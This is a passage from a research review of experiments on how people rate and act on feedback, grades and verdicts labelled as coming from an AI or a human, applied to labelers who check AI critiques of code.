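Researchers often report that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) asked 200 people whether they would trust a human or an algorithm more, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (algorithm). On average, participants favored the human both for recommending a medical treatment (34), which the researchers classed as objective, and for predicting someone's personality (26).

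Across many studies, the distinction between objective and subjective tasks matters less. Zehnle and colleagues' averages were −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even for predictions about romance. Whether people want individual treatment may matter more. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people favored AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and didn't think it needed to consider anyone's particular circumstances. The second condition holds for a check on a file path but may not for a comment on a personal essay.

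People may also respond differently when they have to act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but showed no preference when they evaluated what an AI or a human had written. Li and colleagues' evidence is less clear, because their simple averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behavior (−0.17) were close, and a gap appeared only after they adjusted for other features of the studies. Still, an experiment in which people only rate critiques may miss some resistance they would show if they had to change a mark.

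#### Errors and the ability to learn

Reich and colleagues argue that errors damage trust in algorithms so much because people assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. They told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personalities correctly 80% of the time. People rated the psychologist as more able to learn from mistakes (5.8 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the psychologist slightly more.

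In another experiment, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, and could earn a bonus for picking the accurate one. They saw no accuracy record for the psychologist. When they saw none for the algorithm either, 26.7% chose the algorithm. When they read that it had been right 80% of the time, 50.5% chose it. The share rose to 66.3% when they read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% over the full year.

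The middle figure seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, since telling people about the algorithm's errors almost doubled its share. Different expectations may explain this. People who expected worse would be pleased by a 20% error rate, while people who expected a model to rank 30 states perfectly were bound to be disappointed. Reading a summary may also feel different from watching one forecast after another miss.

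If the improving algorithm judged the same number of personalities each month, its record implies an accuracy of 90% in the second half of the year, which gave people a reason to prefer it whatever they believed about learning. However, when Reich and colleagues attributed both kinds of record to a psychologist in a separate experiment, the improvement made no difference to trust. That fits their explanation that people already assume a human will learn.

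A name can have a similar effect even without a track record. When 200 people could either judge an artwork themselves or leave it to an algorithm, 43.6% chose the algorithm when it was called an "algorithm" and 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". The second name was no evidence of accuracy, so a developer could use a name like it to get people to rely more on a bad critic.

#### Control over the output

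In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

The meta-analyses show the same pattern. Li and colleagues found that people accept AI less when it carries out a task than when it only advises, by about a third of a standard deviation after adjustments. Zehnle and colleagues report an average effect of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, practically zero, for AI with limited autonomy. An AI critic usually only advises, and the labeler still decides on the mark. On this evidence, critics should meet less resistance than most of the systems in these studies.

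### From forecasts to critiques

Most of these experiments gave people a number or a recommendation with no reasons to check. Of the 440 effects in Zehnle and colleagues' data, only 13 came from studies in which the AI explained itself. The average effect was about the same with and without an explanation, but 13 effects are too few to settle whether explanations matter. A participant who is told only that an algorithm estimates a man's weight at 163 pounds has to decide how much to trust the algorithm, whereas a labeler can check the comment on line 12.

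Antoniou's paper includes a model of how much the source should matter when people can also examine the content. In this model, a reader's estimate of an answer's quality is a weighted average of two things: what she expects from that kind of author, and what she can tell from the answer itself. The advantage of a human author over an AI with an identical answer is

p / (p + s) × (expected human quality − expected AI quality) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans),

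where *p* is the precision of her expectations and *s* is the precision of what she learns from the content. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when uncertainty is low.

The same reasoning applies to a critique if "quality" means how likely the critique is to be right. If the comment on line 12 is as informative as the labeler's expectations about its author, half of any difference in those expectations carries over into her judgment. A quick test that makes the comment nine times as informative reduces that share to a tenth. The test doesn't change dislike of AI, which doesn't depend on whether the critique is right. Aversion that comes from doubts about an AI's ability should therefore be weaker for critiques that people can check than for bare forecasts, as long as they do check.

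A critique is also a claim that something is wrong. An estimate of 163 pounds implies that a guess of 180 was too high, but not that the person guessing overlooked anything. The closest parallel in these experiments is the choice between an algorithm's judgment and one's own, where appreciation was weaker. A labeler who has already marked the code correct faces a similar choice when reading a critique.

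Labelers also learn about errors differently from Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, who were told the truth after every practice forecast. A labeler usually discovers that a critique is false only if she checks it, and she may never learn about the bugs that the critic missed. The most careful labelers will therefore notice the most false alarms, and if people judge critics as they judge forecasting models, these labelers will also be the quickest to give up on a useful one. But they don't have to decide once whether to rely on the critic, as the participants did for all their paid forecasts. A labeler who trusts the critic less after a false alarm can check its next comment more carefully, which may improve her marks.

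## What an AI label does to identical feedback

Written feedback resembles an AI critique more closely than a forecast does. Researchers put different labels on the same feedback and measure how people rate it, how it makes them feel and what they do with it.

### Rating feedback and acting on it

Yu (2026), in *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, gave 52 advanced learners of Chinese a short essay about smoking and a set of comments on it. The chatbot Kimi had written all the comments, but Yu told half the students that an AI had written them and the other half that an experienced teacher had. The students rated the comments and then revised the essay.

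Students generally rated the comments higher when they thought a teacher, rather than an AI, had written them. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 4.17 and 3.84 for accuracy, 3.82 and 3.54 for interest, and 4.39 and 4.29 for usefulness. None of the seven differences was statistically significant, and one favored the AI, since students in that group were slightly keener to get more such feedback. Yu concludes that students are biased against AI feedback, but these ratings don't establish that. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The gap in accuracy ratings was 0.46, so there may be a real penalty of that size or none at all.

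Yet the AI-label group replaced words or passages more often, averaging 11.0 replacements compared with 7.6 in the teacher-label group. If the label made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time (p = .017). But Yu compared four kinds of revision, and with four unrelated comparisons, the probability of at least one such gap by chance is about 7%. The differences in additions, deletions and reordering could easily be chance. The number of replacements also varied far more in the AI-label group, so a few very active students may account for much of the difference.

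Yu suggests that students who believed the feedback came from the teacher changed only what it flagged, while the others felt free to go further. If so, the AI-label group may have revised more without accepting more of the suggestions.

The trainee teachers in *AI, Expert or Peer?* also applied different standards when rating feedback and when using it. All 273 read the same flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson and one of 30 comments on it, ten each from experts, fellow students and ChatGPT. They guessed who had written the comment, rated it and rewrote the goal. Only 36% of those who read a ChatGPT comment recognized it as an AI's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

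Among the 85 trainees who read ChatGPT's comments, those who thought a fellow student had written them rated them 1.2 points more useful on a ten-point scale than those who correctly named the AI. Trainees may have guessed AI because they thought poorly of the comments, but this is less likely because the guesses were related to the comments' length and not to the researchers' coding of their quality. *AI, Expert or Peer?* also describes an experiment by Mertens and colleagues that avoids this problem by randomly assigning labels to AI-written messages. Teachers rated the messages as less credible, useful and fair under the AI label, and 73% preferred the version with a teacher's name on it.

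The rewritten goals didn't reflect these beliefs. Trainees followed 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the fellow students'. The coded quality of a comment predicted how many of its suggestions they followed, but neither their belief about the author nor their rating of the comment did. However, the analysis covered only 160 people. Unlike a labeler deciding whether line 12 is really faulty, they were also told to implement the comment's suggestions and not their own ideas, so distrust had little chance to affect their revisions.

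### Feedback at work

An AI label can have a much larger effect when the feedback is supposed to come from a manager. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. It praised them for meeting deadlines and told them to pay more attention to joint discussions. Everyone read the same review, but the researchers gave four different accounts of how the supervisor had produced it:

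| How the supervisor produced the review | Willingness to correct the mistake (1–7) | Feeling about the review (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 4.76 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.48 |
| Reviewed and approved an AI's text | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Passed on an AI's text unchanged | 4.43 | 3.86 |

The drop from 6.02 to 4.43 is large, and it reflects what people said they would do as well as what they thought. But the job was imaginary, and people don't always do what they predict. The supervisor in the last row had also handed a personal duty to a machine and hadn't edited the result, so some of the resentment was probably aimed at the supervisor. Some of the largest effects were on how close people felt to the supervisor and how they expected the review to affect their relationship. A labeler who gets a comment from an AI critic has no reason to feel neglected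 by a colleague.

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) measured employees' behavior in a month-long experiment at an Asian financial company, where 265 new employees phoned borrowers to collect overdue payments. Each day, either an AI system or a human manager reviewed five of an employee's calls and sent an email that highlighted mistakes, such as insulting the customer, and suggested better wording. The company separately randomized who wrote the feedback and who the employee was told had written it. This separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of its label, which the ICLR trial could not do.

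| Who wrote the feedback | Who employees thought wrote it | Money collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | 6.3 |

Feedback written by the AI raised collections by 12.9% on average, whatever its label. The AI pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with the managers' 11, and offered more suggestions for each. Telling employees that an AI had written the feedback lowered collections by 5.4%, whoever had actually written it. If the company had openly replaced its managers' feedback with the AI's, collections would have risen by about 7%, because the label would have taken away about half of the AI's advantage. From that gain alone, the company might have concluded that the AI was only slightly better than a manager.

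The last column shows how many of the mistakes flagged in the first week no longer appeared in the fourth week's feedback. Comparing the AI with the managers on this measure isn't fair, because the AI flagged more mistakes to begin with. The comparison between labels is fairer, because the AI flagged nearly the same number of mistakes for both groups. Employees who received the AI's feedback corrected 23% fewer mistakes when they knew it came from an AI.

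Employees discounted the AI's feedback, giving it less weight than they would have given the same feedback from a manager. They probably also gave it less than it deserved, since the AI had an error rate below 1% in a pilot test and its advice made them better at their jobs. But they had no experience with the system and may not have known how accurate it was.

Tong and colleagues also found that the label did less harm among employees who had been at the company longer, and they suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months. The AI system predates today's language models, and it compared calls with a bank of good examples, a method that suits a scripted job better than open-ended work.

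### When poor AI feedback gets off lightly

A label can change both how much people like feedback and how well they tell good feedback from bad. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and colleagues (2025) found the usual preference for human feedback among 472 university students. The students considered AI a less credible source than humans, and they rated its feedback lower after learning that AI had written it.

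Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), in *Can students judge like experts?*, then asked whether students' judgments matched the quality of the feedback. Using a rubric they developed, they found that AI and human feedback were about equally good. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they found the provider, and much less on how good the feedback was. According to Glessmer's summary, in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2025)*, students could recognize poor feedback from people but were less critical of poor feedback from AI.

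Aversion to AI can't explain that. A student who simply disliked AI feedback would mark all of it down, and would still rate the good above the poor. Suppose three students rate good and poor feedback out of ten:

| | Good feedback | Poor feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student judging human feedback | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Averse student judging AI feedback | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Student judging AI feedback by its source | 5 | 5 | 5 |

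The last two students give AI feedback the same average rating, one point below the human feedback, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would call them equally averse. But only the second student, the averse one, can still choose which comments to act on. Persuading both to add a point to their ratings of AI feedback would correct the second student's ratings, but the third would then give poor feedback a 6, even further above the 4 it deserves.

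That is a failure of the judgment that selective acceptance requires, though the students only rated the feedback and didn't decide whether to follow it. For someone using an AI critic, this failure is worse than mild aversion. A labeler who is slightly too reluctant to believe critiques will miss some real bugs, but one who can't tell true critiques from false ones learns nothing from reading them that she didn't already know from the critic's track record.

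The label may not be the whole cause, because the AI and human feedback in this research also differed in wording. Poor feedback from a language model may be fluent and well organized, so students could have missed its faults more easily than those of, say, a two-word comment from a hurried teaching assistant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show students the same poor feedback under both labels.

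### Labels on the work being judged

An AI label can make people more critical when it is on the work rather than on the critique. In *Human or machine?* (Cao and Zhou, 2026), 60 master's students in translation corrected and then rated two Chinese versions of an English passage about traditional festivals, one by a professional translator and one by GPT-4. Half the students saw the true labels and half saw them swapped, so any difference in quality between the translations cancels out when the labels are compared.

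Students gave translations an average of 12.35 out of 15 under the AI label and 13.67 under the human label. They also made more changes to the supposed AI translations, 7.48 compared with 6.35. They rated 42% of translations as excellent (at least 13 points) under the AI label, compared with 73% under the human label.

In Yu's experiment, a student who rewrites an essay after reading comments may be accepting someone else's critique, but a translator who rewrites a sentence here has found fault with it herself. The translators also rated each text right after editing it, so the label may have lowered their ratings indirectly, by prompting them to look for problems. The number of changes doesn't show whether those problems were real. The AI label helped the translators if they were fixing errors they would otherwise have missed, but wasted their time if they were rewording good sentences.

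The fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues can separate those possibilities, because the researchers knew which comments contained faulty reasoning. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, participants gave the fallacious comments these average ratings:

| Label | Fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
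| No label | 2.40 |

People rated the sound comments about the same under every label, at an average of 3.84, so the AI label didn't make them unfair to good reasoning. It also barely changed their ratings of fallacious comments, which were slightly lower when there was no label. But the human label made people more forgiving of fallacies. Under that label, they rated sound comments only about half a point higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.3 points higher under the AI label.

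Without the unlabeled group, this result would have looked like a bias against AI. Cao and Zhou's experiment had no such group, so the gap between 12.35 and 13.67 could be a penalty for AI, a bonus for humans, or both.

The two experiments did get different results for good work. The AI label lowered the scores of both translations, even though they were of decent quality, but it didn't lower the scores of sound comments. A translation can always be improved a little, so a suspicious editor will find something to change, but a suspicious reader will find less to object to in a valid argument. Nahar and colleagues also introduced participants to logical fallacies beforehand and made half of the comments fallacious, which probably kept people alert to real faults.

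These results suggest that the labeler checking the "/safedir" function might examine it more carefully if she knew a model wrote it. Neither experiment tested whether knowing this would also make her quicker to believe someone else's critique of the code.

### Testing the explanations

The most common explanation is that people judge a message partly by its source credibility, meaning how expert, trustworthy and well-meaning they think its author is, and that they doubt an AI on at least one of these counts. Many students do have low expectations of AI feedback. UTS Education Express' *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback* (2025) describes a survey of 6,960 students, half of whom had sought feedback from generative AI. Among the rest, a common reason for not doing so was doubt about its quality and trustworthiness.

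The trainee teachers who credited ChatGPT's comments to a fellow student rated them about as highly as those who credited them to an expert, and both groups tended to rate them higher than trainees who recognized the AI did. Doubts about expertise alone should also have lowered the ratings from those who credited a student, so this looks more like a preference for people over machines than a ranking by skill. The test is rough, however, and the groups were small, with only 23 trainees crediting an expert. Across all 30 comments, trainees did rate the ones they credited to experts as more useful (7.9 out of ten, compared with 7.0 for fellow students), although these were partly different comments.

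The call-center results also suggest that the label did more than make employees doubt the feedback's accuracy. Each email quoted the employee's own words from the day before, so employees could check many of the reported mistakes. In Antoniou's model, doubts about a source matter less when the content is easy to check, yet the label still reduced collections by 5.4%. In a survey afterwards, employees who thought the feedback came from an AI trusted its quality less and were also more worried about losing their jobs to AI. A person can believe that a critique is correct and still be too demoralized to act on it. The experiment didn't vary trust and worry separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

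Yu offers almost the opposite explanation for the extra revisions, which is that AI feedback is less threatening than a teacher's. Students may hold back with a teacher because they fear exposing their weaknesses or seeming presumptuous, but they have no reason to fear this with a machine. The idea is plausible and has some support. *AI, Expert or Peer?* reports that Kao and Reynolds (2024) found students did better on second-language writing tasks when they believed their feedback was automated than when they believed it came from a teacher.

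But Yu's experiment provides little direct evidence for it. The students were revising someone else's essay, so the comments didn't expose any mistakes of their own, although clumsy revisions might have. The questionnaire asked how burdensome the feedback was to deal with, and the answers were almost the same under both labels (2.51 for the AI and 2.41 for the teacher). The call-center employees found an AI more threatening than a manager, perhaps because the managers who wrote feedback had no say over promotions or dismissals, while an AI might one day take their jobs. How safe an AI's criticism feels may depend on what people think will happen to them afterwards.

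Distrust could also explain the extra revisions. Students who doubted the AI's comments may have gone over the whole essay themselves, much as the translators did with supposed AI translations. Nahar and colleagues found a similar difference in effort, with people spending about 25 minutes on the comments when the label gave a human the main credit and about 28 minutes otherwise.

To help tell these explanations apart, a researcher could repeat Yu's experiment with a few mistaken corrections among the good ones. If the AI label makes students check more carefully, they should reject more of the mistaken corrections than the teacher-label group does, while still accepting most of the good ones. If the label only makes them feel freer to change things, they should be no better than the teacher-label group at telling good corrections from mistaken ones.

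## Harsh verdicts and lenient verdicts

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to re-mark a piece of student work that already had a wrong mark. An AI label gave the existing mark more influence, but only when that mark was too harsh. In the call center, by contrast, an AI label made employees less likely to learn from feedback.

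### The same mark, too low or too high

Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were right. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and randomly varied how many answers were right. In the harsh version, four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

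The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark:

|teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3 in either version, and one who gave the fair mark would have a gap of 0. The average gaps were:

| Version | Colleague label | AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | 0.200 | 0.302 |
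| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.124 | −0.120 |

Teachers fell well short of the fair mark even when they thought a colleague had given the 5. In the harsh version, their marks kept nearly half of the colleague's three-point error, although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. The 5 may not have caused all of that. No group marked the work without seeing a 5 first, and some teachers may have thought that the one wrong answer deserved a deduction of more than two points. In the lenient version, teachers who didn't like giving anyone a 2 would have been far from the fair mark whoever had marked the work before them. The comparison between labels avoids these problems, because they affect both groups equally.

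That comparison shows that teachers gave the harsh AI mark more weight than they gave the same mark from a colleague, and more than a plainly wrong mark deserved.

The paper's main result is that the AI label widened the gap by 22% in the harsh version. This is the adjusted difference of 0.302 divided by the colleague group's average of 1.386. The raw averages differ by only 0.200, or 14%. The adjusted difference comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same county and subject area and adjusts for factors including age, experience and how generously they had marked a sample exercise beforehand. Because the researchers assigned labels at random, the raw difference is also a fair estimate, but adjustment removes some chance differences between the groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, which includes both estimates. On either estimate, the effect is a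 fraction of a mark, and the AI label left at most roughly another tenth of the original error in place.

The label made no significant difference in the lenient version. But the estimate is much less precise there, with a confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

### Testing harsh against lenient

A significant effect in one version and a non-significant effect in the other don't establish that the two effects differ. The researchers tested the difference directly by putting both versions into one model, and they report that the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh marks.

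The separate estimates make this look less certain. They differ by 0.42, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. The two calculations don't necessarily conflict, because both versions included teachers from the same counties, which may make the combined model more precise. Still, the evidence that teachers defer more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague is stronger than the evidence that harshness causes the difference.

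The experiment's public registration gives another reason for caution. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) describes a plan to compare 300 teachers who saw a human's mark with 300 who saw an AI's, and to measure how close they stayed to it, but does not mention harsh and lenient versions. The researchers assigned those versions at random, so they didn't find the split by searching through finished data. But in a simple average of the two estimates, which is closer to the registered comparison, the AI label pulled teachers only about 0.1 points further toward the 5, which could easily be chance.

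### Deferring to a grader they rated lower

After giving their marks, teachers rated the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and understanding on scales from −5 to 5. They rated the AI well below the colleague, by up to two points on some scales in the lenient version. They were also unenthusiastic about AI grading in general. On similar scales, they averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for whether doing so would be ethical.

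Teachers said they distrusted AI, yet they deferred to it more in the harsh version. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this gap between words and behavior was the most surprising finding. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said.

The teachers may have been less inconsistent than this suggests. Of those who wrote down reservations about AI grading, about three in four raised ethical concerns, such as whether an AI would notice that a student had been ill, and only one in four raised technical limits. A teacher can object to an AI grading a sick child and still expect it to count correct answers reliably. The averages also don't show whether the teachers who disliked AI grading were the ones who left its marks alone.

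Goulas and colleagues explain the deference with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a particular belief. The part that runs through perceived ability, for example, is

(effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (change in the gap associated with higher perceived ability).

The second term compares teachers who saw the same label. In the harsh version, the product was 0.218 for ability (about 73% of the label's total effect) and 0.143 for responsibility (about 47%). Goulas and colleagues conclude from this that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

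This is hard to reconcile with the ratings. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first term is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second term is also negative. That would mean that teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. The lenient version doesn't have this problem, because teachers rated the AI lower and those with a lower opinion of the grader corrected its mark more.

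Teachers rated the AI's ability about the same in both versions, but they rated the colleague's lower in the harsh one. That drop seems to explain why the gap between the two was smaller in the harsh version, though the researchers suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. Perhaps teachers hold severity against a person, who might be in a bad mood or dislike the student, but not against a machine.

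Even if the signs fitted, a mediation analysis couldn't establish why teachers deferred, because the researchers randomized the label but not what teachers believed about the grader. A strict teacher might both respect a strict grader and give low marks. And because the ratings came after the marks, a teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged had a reason to rate the grader well. The two shares also can't be added, since they come to 120%. Teachers who rated the grader highly on one scale tended to do so on the others, so the shares overlap. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and propose experiments that vary the evidence of a grader's reliability.

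*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers described an AI manager as either more or less competent, then had it select or reject each participant. Rejected participants reacted less negatively when the manager had been described as more competent. After a favorable decision, the description made little difference. This supports the idea that perceived competence matters most when a verdict is negative, although these participants were receiving a verdict, while the teachers were checking one.

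### Who deferred most

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap most among humanities teachers (by 0.53 points), teachers who rated their technological skills highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The label made little difference among science and mathematics teachers, those who rated their technological skills lower, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree.

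Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that younger, more qualified and more confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The figures don't show that, because they measure how much more of the error each group left when the mark was labelled as an AI's than when it was labelled as a colleague's. Younger teachers might, for example, leave an error of 1.2 under the colleague label and 1.7 under the AI label, while older teachers leave 1.7 under both. Only the younger teachers would show a label effect, but both groups would correct the AI equally well, and the younger teachers would correct colleagues better.

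The differences between groups are also uncertain. Some groups' confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups.

### Bad news about oneself

People also seem to judge AI more favorably after a bad verdict about themselves. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with a total of 2,794 people. In one, 421 American adults imagined a dispute with a coworker over who deserved a bonus. Either a human resources manager or an AI system decided for or against them, and they rated the decision-maker's fairness on a seven-point scale.

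When the decision went against them, people rated the AI as fairer than the manager by 0.53 points. When it went in their favor, they rated the AI 0.31 points lower than the manager, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 177 students in Asia gave similar results, with the AI rated 0.72 points higher after unfavorable decisions and 0.23 points lower after favorable ones. In both experiments, Choi and Chao found that the difference between the AI's and the manager's ratings changed significantly depending on whether the decision was favorable.

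Bad news didn't always make the AI seem fairer. In two other experiments, people imagined that they had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. The AI seemed fairer when the penalty was dismissal, but not when it was a three-month suspension, perhaps because people thought a speeding driver deserved to be suspended but not fired. If so, the AI has an advantage when a verdict seems too severe, rather than whenever the news is bad, which would fit the teachers' results better.

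Choi and Chao think that people see AI as fairer because they see it as unemotional. To test this, they had 218 students practice clicking on dots and told all of them, however well they had done, that an AI or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory. The students then had to do five more rounds. Those judged by the AI found it fairer, and a mediation analysis linked this to the AI seeming unemotional but not to it seeming objective. The analysis also linked higher fairness ratings to better scores in the final round, but students gave the ratings after that round, so doing well may have made them more forgiving. In the other experiments, the evidence that people accept an AI's bad news more readily also depends on their fairness ratings, and has the same weakness as the teachers' mediation analysis.

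This explanation doesn't easily fit the Greek teachers, who rated the AI as less fair than a colleague but still deferred to its harsh mark. Perceived fairness accounted for almost none of the label's effect on them. The two experiments may therefore have found similar patterns for different reasons. An employee who loses a bonus has a motive to suspect the manager who decided it, while a teacher checking someone else's marking has nothing at stake.

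In an article for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) warn that the main danger is resignation rather than rebellion, and they recommend teaching people that AI can be biased. They tested such a reminder on some of the 1,092 people in their last experiment, all of whom imagined losing the bonus. Choi and Chao report each group's fairness ratings relative to the overall average. The AI was rated 0.14 points above average and the AI with a bias warning 0.01 above, so the manager was about 0.15 below. The warning seems to have removed a little under half of the AI's advantage over the manager, but that reduction could be due to chance.

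#### Results that point the other way

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven studies in which people responded less positively to good news from an algorithm than from a human, with a smaller difference for bad news. Choi and Chao found that the label mattered most for unfavorable decisions, but in both sets of experiments the AI compares better with a human after bad news than after good. The results differ on whether people respond better to the AI than to the human after bad news. Choi and Chao suggest that this depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Applicants in the earlier research hoped to gain something new, such as membership of an organization, while Choi and Chao's participants risked losing their standing in one they already belonged to.

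A school experiment is a more direct challenge. Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 250 seventh-grade students in China to imagine getting 6 out of 10 for mathematics homework. On a seven-point scale, their average acceptance of the mark was 4.48 when it came from their teacher and 3.47 when it came from an AI. Some also read the reason for the mark, which was that they had lost four points for skipping steps. The reason raised the teacher's fairness rating from 3.17 to 3.99 on a five-point scale, but the AI's only from 2.86 to 3.11.

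These students were comparing an AI with a teacher they knew, whereas the human resources manager was a stranger. But Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned four whole classes, one to each combination of grader and explanation, so a class that got on unusually well with its mathematics teacher could have produced much of the difference. Since every student got a 6, the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted the AI more or less if it had given them a 9.

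### What this could mean for AI critics

An AI critic's job is to report faults, so nearly everything it writes is negative. If people defer more to an AI when it is too severe, labelers might accept more false critiques from an AI critic than from a colleague. This is an inference, since the teachers saw a mark without a written critique. The label also changed their marks by only a few tenths of a point.

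More deference isn't always harmful, since most of a good critic's comments are true. But in the experiment, every mark the teachers saw was wrong, so following it could only make their own marks worse. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI label makes people worse at telling correct severe verdicts from incorrect ones.

A negative critique can also be lenient. The Greek teachers saw the same 5 in both versions, and whether it was harsh or lenient depended on the work. If line 12 of the "/safedir" function has a security hole and an AI critic calls the line slightly untidy, the comment is negative but far too lenient. The teachers' results give reason to expect extra deference when a critic calls a harmless line a critical vulnerability, but not when it makes a comment like this one.

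Exaggeration of this kind can be hard to catch even when the fault is real. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* points out that finding a weakness doesn't settle how much it should influence a decision. A labeler can run the function and confirm that it fails on an unusual file name, but she can't learn from the test whether to deduct one point or five. If she takes the critic's word for how serious the fault is, she may give too low a mark even after checking the critique carefully.

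The effect may also be smaller with critics. Some teachers may have raised a colleague's harsh mark out of sympathy for the student, but a labeler has no similar reason to defend a chatbot's code. The teachers also saw only one mark each. A labeler who reads hundreds of comments from the same critic will learn that it finds fault with almost everything, and may stop being impressed by its severity.

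## Critiques of the reader's own judgment

The Greek teachers were checking a mark that someone else had given. The labeler has already marked the "/safedir" function correct, so accepting the comment on line 12 would mean admitting a mistake. That gives her reasons to resist the comment beyond the usual reluctance to take advice.

### Reasons to hold on to a finished judgment

The simplest reason is that the labeler has already committed to her judgment. She has finished with the function, and reopening it would take time and perhaps hurt her pride. An experimenter could test this by showing some labelers the comment before they mark the function and others the same comment afterwards. If commitment is the problem, the late comment should have less influence, and the difference should be about as large when the comment is attributed to a colleague instead of an AI.

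She may also be overconfident about her ability to spot bugs. If so, showing her some of her past mistakes should make her more open to critiques from anyone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a paper on how an illusion of competence can hinder people's use of AI advice, describes a tutorial that could do this. Before the main logic problems, some participants tried four others, saw how they had done and read an explanation of any answer they got wrong. If a tutorial like this makes labelers accept more true critiques from colleagues but not from an AI, something other than overconfidence is keeping them from accepting the AI's.

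Loss of authority is harder to isolate. The labeler's job is to judge, and a critic that corrects her takes over part of that job. She might resent a correction from a junior assistant just as much, so an experimenter could compare the AI with a junior human rather than with a peer. The experimenter could also phrase the correction as a question ("Could a file in '/safedir-old' pass this check?"), which leaves the verdict to her.

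Dislike of AI should lower her acceptance of AI critiques even when her own judgment isn't at stake. Suppose labelers accept these shares of true critiques:

| | Critique from a colleague | Critique from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of a stranger's mark | 70% | 60% |
| Of the labeler's own mark | 45% | 35% |

Here, ownership lowers acceptance by 25 percentage points and the AI label lowers it by 10. If the last figure in the table were 15% instead, that would mean labelers particularly object to being corrected by a machine.

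### The ICLR 2025 trial

Thakkar and colleagues ran a trial at ICLR 2025 to measure what people do when an AI criticizes work they have just submitted. Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get AI comments. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. About 16% of the feedback group got no comments, mostly because the system found nothing worth raising. The other 18,946 reviews got three or four comments each on average.

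Reviewers updated 27% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9% of the control reviews. This comparison may slightly overstate the comments' effect, because the 27% figure leaves out reviews that the system rated as already good, whose writers may have had less reason to revise. But even if none of those writers changed anything, the update rate for the whole feedback group would still be 22%. The comments therefore raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points.

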